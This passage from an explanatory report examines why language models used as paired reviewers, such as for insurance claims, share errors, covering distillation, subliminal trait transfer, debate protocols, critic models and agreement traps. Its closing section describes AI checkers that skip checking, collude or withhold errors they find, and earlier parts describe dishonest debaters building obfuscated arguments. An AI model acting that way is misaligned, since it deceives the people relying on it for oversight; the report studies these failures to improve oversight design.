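Kohli also tested whether hard cases explain the correlation, by shuffling each judge's errors among sentence pairs on which people disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains little of it. Difficulty for models may explain more. The judges shared a tendency to answer "contradiction" too readily, which accounted for about half of the wrong votes on the 51 pairs that all nine got wrong. They may have applied the word more strictly than the annotators did. Two systems that review insurance claims could likewise both read "sudden damage" too strictly and refuse the same valid claims.

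Models also tend to give the same wrong answers to specialist questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure seems to be a share of the failing models, which would make it higher than the share of pairs that match. For example, if nine out of ten failing models choose one option, 80% of the pairs among them match.

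A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the 305 questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a perfect reviewer who saw every disputed question could have corrected nearly all of the errors. That reviewer would have had to read at least 205 questions, because the models were all right on 95 and all wrong on five. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that how often all the models fail on the same question limits the gain from voting among them or picking one model per question. Human review has a looser limit, since an error escapes review only if all the models give the same wrong answer.

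Models also converge when there is no list of options. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested open models on competition mathematics, where the number of possible wrong answers is practically unlimited. In one problem set, when several models got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. In a separate test on yes/no questions, five models answered each question 25 times, and none of five ways of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer. Sampling with more randomness changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. Running one system twice is therefore a very weak check. The two GPT-5.4 runs that both missed about 40 eligible studies also suggest this.

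### Overlapping web text

Most researchers who find shared errors mention shared training text as a possible cause. This is plausible, since models trained on thousands of copies of the same popular misconception may well repeat it. But the fact that two models make the same errors does not prove that shared text caused them.

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four model families described features of the world's writing systems, such as the direction of a script, and all four leaned the same way on the same features. The paper attributes this to the web, arguing that the families have almost nothing else in common, but they share a good deal more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) lists three possible causes of a similar result: overlapping training text, similar human feedback and the transformer design that nearly all language models use. Comparing finished models cannot separate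 the effects of these causes.

Another difficulty with the measurement in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is that some of the reported overlap in errors comes from the unpredictability of events. On 568 yes/no forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where the error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). All the models face the same outcome, so their errors move together even if their reasoning has no flaw in common. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have a correlation of exactly 1.

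*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates by small models, also leaves open why the models share errors. The causes could include knowledge from similar text, the way the questions were built, and mistakes in the answer key. Answer-key mistakes seem less important after an audit, which flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible key errors. Removing those questions changed the average error per question by only about 5%.

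An experiment by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues shows that shared factual knowledge from web text cannot be the only reason models agree. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each to several models and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No option was correct, so facts learned from the web could not help. Some pairs of models still chose the same letter more often than their general preferences for particular letters would produce, with agreement beyond chance as high as 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement.

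Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the result to similar designs and "shared inductive biases", meaning similar tendencies in how models generalise. The experiment does not establish this explanation. Two models might, for example, both favour a letter that appears in the string because they picked up that habit from the same multiple-choice tests on the web. Stronger evidence would come from training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and comparing their mistakes.

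### Common base models and copied answers

The case for common lineage as a source of identical mistakes is stronger, because the connection between two models is sometimes public. Meta built an image-reading version of Llama from an earlier text-only version. In Kim and colleagues' data, the two chose the same option on 97% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. An insurer could easily buy such a pair without knowing it, since many companies sell products built on another company's base model.

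Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, both failed on about 22% of HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The overlap is puzzling because the researchers knew of no public statement that connects the two models. A human who reviewed only the models' disagreements would have seen almost none of the questions that both got wrong.

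A developer can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. The student model learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones, so two students of one teacher will probably make some of the same mistakes. The steering network in Arguing Machines had a milder form of this problem because it was trained on Autopilot's driving.

A developer might hope to prevent this by removing any bad answers from the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a result, which they called subliminal learning, that makes this look less safe. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

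1. Instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as wolves.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Train a student model on the remaining numbers.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

In Nief and colleagues' tests with a Qwen model, the student mentioned wolves in about 9% of its replies before training. After training, it did so in 50% of replies with the model's default instructions and 98% with instructions that called it ChatGPT. Unlike the surveys of finished models, this experiment tested causes. When the researchers changed the teacher, the student changed too, although a reader would have found no reference to wolves in the training numbers.

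Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to shared starting weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. If a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, training it to imitate the teacher on any task tends to make it more like the teacher in general. Their attempts to pass a trait between models with different starting weights mostly failed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same model.

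Studies disagree about how widely this applies. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small addition to the model. It also largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that the effect requires neither LoRA nor a shared starting point, training corpus, size or architecture. It used base models that had not yet been trained as chat assistants, which may account for some of the difference. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral.

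*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models, each on the output of the one before. When the first student picked up a trait, it usually faded only slowly in later generations. Two products could therefore share a trait inherited from a common ancestor several generations back.

The experiments show that a trait such as a fondness for wolves can pass through data that looks harmless, but they did not test insurance claims decisions or measure how many identical errors two commercial systems make because they were trained on the same teacher's outputs. Ordinary copying of visible wrong answers is probably the larger risk. An insurer can reasonably ask both vendors which base model they started from and whose outputs they trained on, though the Palmyra example suggests that public information may not settle these questions.

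### Similar human feedback

After initial training, developers usually have people rate a model's replies and then train the model to produce replies that people prefer. If raters like confident, conventional answers, separate models could learn to make the same conventional mistakes and state them confidently. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that feedback may lead models to express confidence in similar ways. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues propose that models give confident wrong answers to hard questions because training rewards typical-sounding replies.

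There is less evidence here than for common lineage. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's programs were less varied than those it had learned from, and the loss of variety was greater after training on human feedback. That concerns variety within one model, and a model can repeat itself without resembling any other. A direct test would train copies of one base model on ratings from different groups of people and count the errors the copies share. Neither *The Oracle's Fingerprint* nor *Consensus is Not Verification* includes such a test.

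### One inaccurate document in both inputs

Two otherwise unrelated systems can make the same mistake if they read the same inaccurate document. If a plumber's invoice gives the wrong date for a leak, both systems may read it perfectly and return the same wrong answer. Babbage's complaint about human computers who used the same misprinted tables applies here too.

The size of the problem depends on how common such documents are. If 1% of 10,000 claims contain a misleading invoice, and each system independently accepts it nine times in ten, both are wrong on 81 claims. The insurer's two systems would produce the same number of false agreements from all other causes combined if their errors were independent. Replacing one system with another company's product would not reduce the 81 errors unless the new product accepted misleading invoices less often.

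Manrique and colleagues provide the nearest measurement, although it involves a missing document rather than a misleading one. Two of the ten hardest questions in their test concerned government resolution 368 of 2014, whose text the models did not receive. All 15 models failed one of these questions, and all but one failed the other. Only one model correctly answered another question, which depended on a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues thought was too recent to be in the models' training data.

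This source of shared error is also the easiest to reduce. The insurer could give one system the policyholder's file and the other a record from a different source, such as the plumber's booking system. The systems would disagree more often, because records differ for innocent reasons, but comparing their answers would test the policyholder's file as well as the first system's reading of it.

### Buying the second system from another vendor

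The usual advice is to use models from different companies. The AI search company Perplexity sells Model Council, which sends a question to Claude, GPT and Gemini and treats agreement among them as a reason for confidence. Engelland describes the product in *Why consensus is not verification*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, and warns that models from different families share errors, but ends by telling executives that agreement among their AI advisors is "your green light".

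Kohli's results give little support for choosing judges from different developers to avoid shared errors. The two pairs of judges from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different developers, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Part of that drop comes from having fewer judges, but the average correlation among the remaining judges must also have risen, to about 0.44, because the most accurate judges tended to fail on the same sentences.

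Manrique and colleagues also found that the models they tested clustered by capability more than by vendor, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems, because the clustering was based on how often models gave the same answer, right or wrong. Two models that are each right about 90% of the time will look similar on that measure even if they share no mistakes.

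Gorbett and colleagues tested the advice most directly. They used 15 models whose weights are public, from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J), with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements from five datasets were true. The datasets covered simple facts and comparisons, popular misconceptions, yes/no questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is positive. This produced 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

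Besides the models' yes/no outputs, they used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input while it processes a statement. They fitted each probe on labelled examples. A "mass-mean" probe computes the average activity for true statements and for false ones, then assigns a new statement to the nearer average. A logistic probe uses logistic regression to fit a dividing line between the two groups. In the results below, false agreement is the share of false statements that both probes in a pair classify as true.

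| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families clearly lowered the correlation, but false agreement fell by less than a percentage point with one kind of probe and rose by half a point with the other. Part of the reason is that two of the five families happened to contain only one model each. Those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the three larger families, where same-family and mixed pairs were about equally accurate. With mass-mean probes, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.30 and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation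 fell from 0.42 to 0.38 and false agreement stayed at 8.4%.

The correlation, ρ, affects only one of the two terms in the joint-error formula, and in these data each term accounted for about half of the false agreement. If each probe accepts 21% of false statements, reducing ρ from 0.36 to 0.30 lowers the rate of false agreement by about one percentage point. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but having each probe accept only 19% of false statements would lower it slightly more. Gorbett and colleagues also suspect that errors cluster on statements that are hard for every model, which using models from different families would not change.

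Like the unusual replacement system in the earlier example, a product from another vendor helps the insurer only if it is nearly as accurate as the system it replaces. If, for illustration, the new product lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 and erred on 8% of claims, as system B does, false agreements would fall from 373 to 292 in 10,000 claims. If it erred on 12%, there would still be 373 false agreements, and the insurer would have about 400 more disputes to settle than with system B.

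Some studies have found a clearer benefit from mixed panels. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a project at Amazon, used seven models from different developers, each with three prompts, to check product descriptions in four languages. Three judges from different model families, with one prompt each, reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for a single model given three prompts. The full panel of 21 judges outperformed each of its members. An expert checked 100 of the original labels that all 21 judges had agreed with and overturned none.

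That panel's errors were also correlated, at 0.36 on average, which by Kohli's formula makes 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent votes. The accuracy figures also favour the panel somewhat, because Scarinci and colleagues accepted most labels as correct when the panel's majority matched the original label. The clean result for unanimous cases is still encouraging, and contrasts with the 9% error rate among Kohli's unanimous verdicts. Whether a colour appears in a product title is presumably a much clearer question than whether one sentence contradicts another.

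*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) recounts another favourable result, in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 human forecasters. The test had only 31 questions, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. It also did not test whether 12 models from one company would have done worse.

The studies seem to conflict mostly because they compared different things. Scarinci and colleagues compared different models with repeated use of one model, as did Nogueira and colleagues in their test of voting among AI-written programs, and both found that variety helped. Gorbett and colleagues compared models from different families with models from one family and found little gain. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* made both comparisons. On one set of questions, errors correlated at 0.91 between two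 answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from two different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. The insurer should certainly use a second model, but it gains much less from requiring that model to come from a different company.

Kim and colleagues' figures broadly fit this reading. On the leaderboards, a shared developer raised matching errors by only two to seven points. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to office work than a multiple-choice test, and compared the ratings with human ones. In the résumé task, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

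Gorbett and colleagues' experiment has limits that matter to buyers of commercial products. They fitted the probes on labelled data, while a deployed reviewer reads a file and writes an answer. Both probes in a pair learned from the same examples, which could have made them fail alike. Fitting them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation by 0.04 for logistic probes, hardly changed it for mass-mean probes, and left false agreement unchanged. Gorbett and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the six models that offered it. This may have made little difference, or even understated the overlap, because Kohli's judges shared more errors when they reasoned first. The experiment left out the leading closed models, but Kohli's panel included them and showed a similarly small effect of model family.

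The statements were also benchmark items, not insurance claims, and a pair's record on film reviews may be a poor guide to its record on burst-pipe claims. Even within the benchmarks, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the model pair and dataset, whereas changing the model family made a difference of only one point. An insurer choosing between two candidate systems would learn more by running both on a few hundred old claims whose correct outcomes it has established than by checking who made the systems.

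## What debate between the systems adds

An insurer could also have one system look for faults in the other's answer before anyone decides whether a human should see the claim. Research on this is mostly called debate. It mainly aims to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided, so its results need some adapting before they apply to disagreement-only escalation.

### The debate game

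Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the standard version while they were at OpenAI. Two agents play a game in front of a human judge:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
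5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent learns to win as often as possible.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two agents debating where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent expects that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. There may be thousands of other relevant points, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, but the judge hears only a single line of argument, chosen by two opponents who both want to win.

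The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a photograph that the judge could not see. Alice says truthfully that a certain spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who must claim the animal is a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice can reveal. Lying proved extremely difficult, but Irving and colleagues treat the claim as one to test separately in each setting.

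"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a test without people. The judge was a small neural network that identified handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When two players took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, the correct digit won on 88.9% of the images. One player always had the correct answer, so the test could not show what happens when neither does.

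Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four things someone would have to establish before relying on a system trained this way: the system has become good at the game, skill at the game implies that it is mostly honest, it will stay honest in use, and the setting tolerates some errors.

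If the insurer trained both of its systems like this, each would have a reason to challenge a wrong answer they shared. Suppose both return "pay" on a claim that should be refused. Either system could gain by switching to "refuse" and winning the argument, whereas some other reward schemes would reward it for staying silent. But this incentive only helps if at least one system notices that the pipe had been leaking since spring.

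### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate can settle questions that are too large for the judge to work through, because the debaters can keep halving the dispute. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. She splits that into two from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the figure for 9 to 12. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that 9 is prime, which the judge can check. Thirty splits are enough for a count up to a billion, and the judge only has to add the figures in each split and then test one number. If Bob had also thought there were seven primes, he would have had nothing to challenge.

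Irving and colleagues relate this to the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who checks one agent's answer can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. With two agents who both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger. It contains every problem a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it took. They offer this as an analogy, since neither people nor trained networks play perfectly.

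*Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, had already applied the idea to outsourced calculations. A client with a weak computer sends a long calculation to several servers it does not trust. If two servers return different results, the client acts as referee. It can ask both for the state of the calculation at the halfway point. If the two states match, the first difference comes later, and otherwise it comes earlier. Each question halves the range, so about twenty questions find the first differing step in a million. The client performs that one step itself and rejects the server that got it wrong. Digital fingerprints of the intermediate states prevent a server from changing the states it reports during the questioning.

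The client is guaranteed to find the right result as long as at least one server is honest, which a majority vote cannot guarantee. The guarantee fails when no server is honest or, in the insurer's case, when neither system is right. If both systems return the same wrong result, the referee has no disagreement to examine. If they return different wrong results, the referee finds a real mistake but may still approve a wrong answer.

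Suppose two systems calculate the payment for a floor of 20 square metres, and both use an old price list. They multiply the area by $150 instead of the current $180 to get $3,000, then add $1,000 for labour. System A subtracts the $500 deductible and returns $3,500, while system B omits the deductible and returns $4,000. The first difference is the deductible, so the referee rules for A and pays $3,500. The correct payment is $4,100, so B's rejected answer was closer. The referee never looked at the price because the systems agreed on it, whereas an adjuster who read the whole file might have noticed that it was out of date.

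### What later protocols guarantee

Most arguments, unlike calculations, don't have steps that anyone can repeat. The effort that debate demands is also a problem. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the 2018 scheme assumed an honest debater who could simulate another system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem. The honest side can win even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many steps.

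Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that these protocols cover a limited class of problems. Outside that class, a dishonest debater may be able to build what researchers call an obfuscated argument, which supports a false conclusion with so many plausible parts that the opponent cannot find the flawed one in any reasonable time. The claim that lies are easy to refute then fails, even with an honest and equally capable opponent.

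In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to deal with this. It works on problems that can be split into parts so that small errors in the parts do not overturn the whole. As Li and colleagues describe it, the guarantee holds on average over a range of questions. Debaters trained to win as often as possible would be honest on all but a small fraction of them. Every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the reply may depend on that strategy in a complicated way, so the opponent has to discover it during training.

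Li and colleagues' own protocol covers the same class of problems and gives a guarantee for each question. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob either shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them or picks one to examine further. The process repeats for a fixed number of levels, and a human judges the last small claim.

In their example, Alice claims that two thirds of the published papers in a field support a statistical assumption, and everyone has accepted that a majority would be enough. If her conclusion is false, at most half of the papers support the assumption, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of them, which is at least a quarter of the papers on her list. Bob can pick a paper from the list at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of catching her, without knowing where the mistakes are. If Alice instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support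 the assumption, a single misdescribed paper could overturn her conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him win by pointing out that her conclusion could depend on a single paper.

Li and colleagues measure this fragility with a number called fractional block sensitivity, written here as s. It is about 4 in the first example and 50 in the second. A payment that requires five separate conditions to hold has an s of 5, because one false condition is enough to overturn it. If a claim splits into smaller claims over d levels, Bob's random choices lead to a false statement with a probability of at least:

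chance of catching a false claim = 1 ÷ s^d

With an s of 4 and three levels, this chance is 1 in 64. Bob would need about 190 attempts for a 95% chance of success, each ending in a human judgement. That is a lot for one insurance claim, but far fewer than the 970,299 smaller claims that three levels of 99 parts would produce. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better unless it uses known structure in the human judgements.

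Under their protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. If the claim is true, Alice can always win, and if it is false, Bob can win with overwhelming probability. This result assumes that the human judgement at the end counts as correct by definition, that all parties agree in advance on how the parts determine the whole, and that the claim can be split in a way that is not too fragile. A true conclusion that rests on 50 of 99 papers would lose because its split is too fragile.

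The protocol offers some protection against false agreement because Bob challenges every claim, whether or not he suspects an error. This works like an audit sample drawn from the parts of a single case. The protection disappears if Bob can stay out of the debate after reading the file and finding nothing wrong.

### Assigned or chosen opposition

A designer who uses debate has to decide whether the second system must oppose the first. In a yes/no case, only assigned opposition guarantees that one system argues for the right answer, even if both would have returned the wrong one on their own. One argues for "pay" and the other for "refuse", and the one arguing for refusal may go back to the invoice and find the word "corrosion". With five possible categories, this guarantee no longer holds, since both systems may be arguing for wrong ones.

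Assigning the systems opposite sides makes every case a disputed one. In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.3, the insurer's adjusters reviewed 1,152 of 10,000 claims, but with assigned sides they would have to judge debates on all 10,000. The same problem arises when one debater picks a side and the other must take the opposite one, a format that Elasky and colleagues credit to earlier work. The insurer could have another AI system judge the debates and send only the close ones to a human, and Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts. But that model would then determine which cases a human reviews, and no human would review its confident mistakes.

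Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested how persuasively models argue for and against their own answers in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, several times and in different words, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. They treated a model's consistent answer as its belief. The models then debated one another in front of a fifth model, and were more persuasive when they argued for their own answers. This should help the truth when one system has the right answer and the other does not. When both have the wrong answer, it works against the truth, because the debater assigned to the right side is arguing against its own answer.

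If the second system is allowed to agree with the first, the human again has fewer cases to review, but both systems can again agree on a wrong answer. An experiment by Carro and colleagues suggests that some of this agreement may have nothing to do with the merits of a case. Before some debates, they described to a model a judge whose character clashed with the model's own answer, then let the model choose a side. The models tended to choose the side the judge seemed to favour. If the insurer's instructions to both systems describe a strict claims manager, both may return "refuse" partly for that reason. The experiment used questions without a correct answer, so it could not measure how often the choice led to an error.

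An insurer can avoid part of this dilemma by using the two methods in sequence. The systems first answer separately, then debate only the claims on which they differ, and an adjuster reads each debate. This keeps the review queue at 1,152 claims and may help the adjuster decide, but the 324 false agreements remain.

### A critic that chooses its stance

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a critic that was free to agree with the solution it reviewed. A model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and the two roles exchanged arguments. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions when the first role argued for them without a critic. Hidden tests and the puzzles' official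 answers determined whether each solution was actually correct.

The critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of model and judge, raising the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100. The score is an average that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the score changed by less than two points. One of the three gains fell from 14 points to 7 when the judge received simpler instructions.

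Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of all cases in which the judge endorsed a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. With the larger Qwen model, for instance, it fell from 16.0% to 8.7%. About 26% of that model's solutions were wrong, so the judge went from endorsing roughly three fifths of them to a third.

The judge ruled on every case, including those on which the critic agreed. To apply disagreement-only escalation, one has to look at the critic's decisions alone. The paper gives these as percentages, which convert to the following counts:

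| Model in both roles | Tasks | Wrong solutions | Critic objected to wrong solution | Critic agreed with wrong solution | Critic objected to right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 120 | 45 | 35 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 119 | 47 | 23 | 24 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 976 | 257 | 187 | 70 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 982 | 318 | 148 | 170 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 988 | 344 | 216 | 128 | 106 |

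The judge's score improved in the first three rows. Across all five rows, the critics agreed with about 402 wrong solutions and objected to about 172 right ones, so 70% of their errors were failures to object. A human who reviewed only the objections would have read 781 of the 3,185 solutions and could have corrected 609 of the 1,011 wrong ones, compared with about 248 if the 781 had been chosen at random. The other 402 wrong solutions would have passed without review, and about one in six of the solutions the critics agreed with would have been wrong.

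These critics were the same model that wrote the solution, so they were likely to miss the same things. They also saw the solution before forming a view. Elasky and colleagues had an AI model classify the critics' reasoning, and in at least 85% of the wrong endorsements it examined, the critic had accepted the solution's approach without testing it. On a puzzle, for example, the critic would adopt the proposed rule and confirm that the solution followed it. A critic from a different model, or one that had to produce its own solution first, might do better, but the experiment included neither.

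Elasky and colleagues find that a critic helps a judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the objection instead of merely repeating it. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Because the study tested only five pairings, these two conditions are a plausible explanation more than an established rule. The critic also helps less as judges improve. When a larger Qwen model replaced the original judge, the critic's benefit dropped from 14 points to about 3. A competent adjuster may therefore gain little from reading the critic's arguments, but the critic's objections would still be useful for choosing which files to open.

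Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the judge's score. In most pairings, nearly all verdicts were the same when the judge saw only the critic's first statement, so an insurer could skip the debate and ask for a single critique, which costs much less.

A critic can also be right to reject an answer but give a false reason. In one of the published transcripts, the critic rejected a program that was wrong, but claimed that it printed 12 for one input and 0 for another. The program reproduced in the transcript prints 16 and 1, which are the correct values. The judge noted that the program handled the second input properly and approved it. Elasky and colleagues say the judge ignored a valid counterexample, but that does not fit the code they print. The case is more worrying if the counterexample was invalid, because an adjuster who carefully checks the critic's reason and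 finds it baseless could also approve a wrong answer.

### Talking until the systems agree

Two systems can also exchange arguments to reach agreement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, took 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers. The models discussed each question for up to five turns. On every turn, each model identified the premise or step that caused the disagreement and either kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weaker model read the discussion and gave the final answer. Its answers were right 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which neither model could change its position.

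The gap is large, but neither score is high. One of the two original answers was always right, so choosing at random would have scored 50%. Always taking the stronger model's answer would have scored 64.6%. The discussions did a little better than the stronger model in one pair (67.6% against 64.9%) and clearly worse in the other (56.5% against 64.4%). Discussion's advantage over debate also depended on a weak judge. With more capable judges, debate scored about three points higher.

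Jiang and colleagues call it an "agreement trap" when a discussion ends with both models on the wrong answer. For one judge, they report the outcomes of 619 discussions. The models reached agreement in 607, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of those. Given this judge's accuracy, more than a third of the discussions must have ended in the trap, even though one of the models had started with the right answer in each of them.

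If an insurer compares the systems' answers only after they have discussed the claims, nearly all disputes will have become agreements. If the insurer's 1,152 disputes went the same way as these discussions, about 23 would reach an adjuster and roughly 400 would become false agreements, in addition to the existing 324. The total would be not far below the 800 errors that system B makes alone. Insurance claims are presumably easier than these exam questions, so the damage might be smaller. Still, the insurer should record both systems' first answers and escalate the claims on which those answers differ, even if it then lets the systems discuss them to identify the main point of disagreement for the adjuster.

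The experiment provides no estimate of how often the models agreed on a wrong answer from the start, because Jiang and colleagues kept only the questions on which the first answers differed and one was right. This selection is reasonable for comparing two ways of settling disputes. They also assumed that both models follow their instructions and argue in good faith.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that systems that begin with the same wrong answer would talk each other out of it. The study measured how confident eight small open models, with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters, were in statements such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory, and how a model's confidence changed when it learned of another agent's confidence. Dhayalkar then ran groups of 12 copies of a model for eight rounds, and used the measurements to simulate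 groups of 10,000.

In the simulations, groups became confident in false claims for four of the eight models and rejected them for the other four. The real groups of 12 showed a similar split. On false claims, copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finished with an average confidence of 73%, while copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model finished at 14%. With each exchange, the two smallest models' confidence rose by about the same amount whether the claim was true or false, so they were simply agreeing. How the agents were connected made almost no difference, but the tone of their messages did. In one model's simulations, average confidence over all the claims tested ended at 30% with assertive messages and 61% with hedged ones.

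These models are far weaker than the ones an insurer would buy, and each group contained copies of a single model. The real groups also discussed only two false claims. Larger models from different companies may well resist better. Dhayalkar recommends testing a model before letting it confer with others, by showing it another agent's opinion on claims known to be false and measuring whether its own confidence rises. An insurer could run this test on old insurance claims that both of its systems decided wrongly.

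## Collusion and lack of effort

The false agreements described so far mostly came from errors that neither system noticed. A wrong answer can also stand because neither system looked for errors, or because one found the error and did not report it. An insurer's log would show two matching answers in all three cases, but the remedies differ. If both systems misread what the plumber's invoice says about corrosion, replacing one with a different system may help. That won't help much if neither system is rewarded for reading the invoice, or if both do better when errors go unreported.

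Economists have studied lack of effort and collusion for decades, mainly among people and firms that respond to rewards. Training pushes a language model towards whatever its developer rewards, and the company that sells the model has to pay for computing, which gives it a reason to use less. The economists' models apply to AI systems only to the extent that one of these pressures affects the systems' answers.

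### When checking costs more than it earns

A checker that responds only to rewards will look for errors if:

chance of finding an error × reward for finding it > cost of looking

A system has less reason to check its partner's work when the partner is more accurate, because each check is less likely to find an error. Suppose system A is wrong on 10% of 10,000 claims and system B acts as its critic. A thorough check costs B's vendor $0.50 in computing per claim and finds 60% of A's errors. The insurer pays the vendor $10 for each objection that an adjuster upholds and deducts $2 for each one the adjuster overrules, so objecting at random loses money. For simplicity, assume that a thorough check never leads to a mistaken objection.

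Each check costs the vendor $0.50 and earns it an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × $10, or $0.60, so the vendor runs the checks. They find 600 errors and leave 400. The insurer then upgrades A, halving its error rate to 5%. A check now earns an average of only $0.30, so the vendor does better if B approves everything unread. All 500 of A's errors then remain, 100 more than remained before the upgrade.

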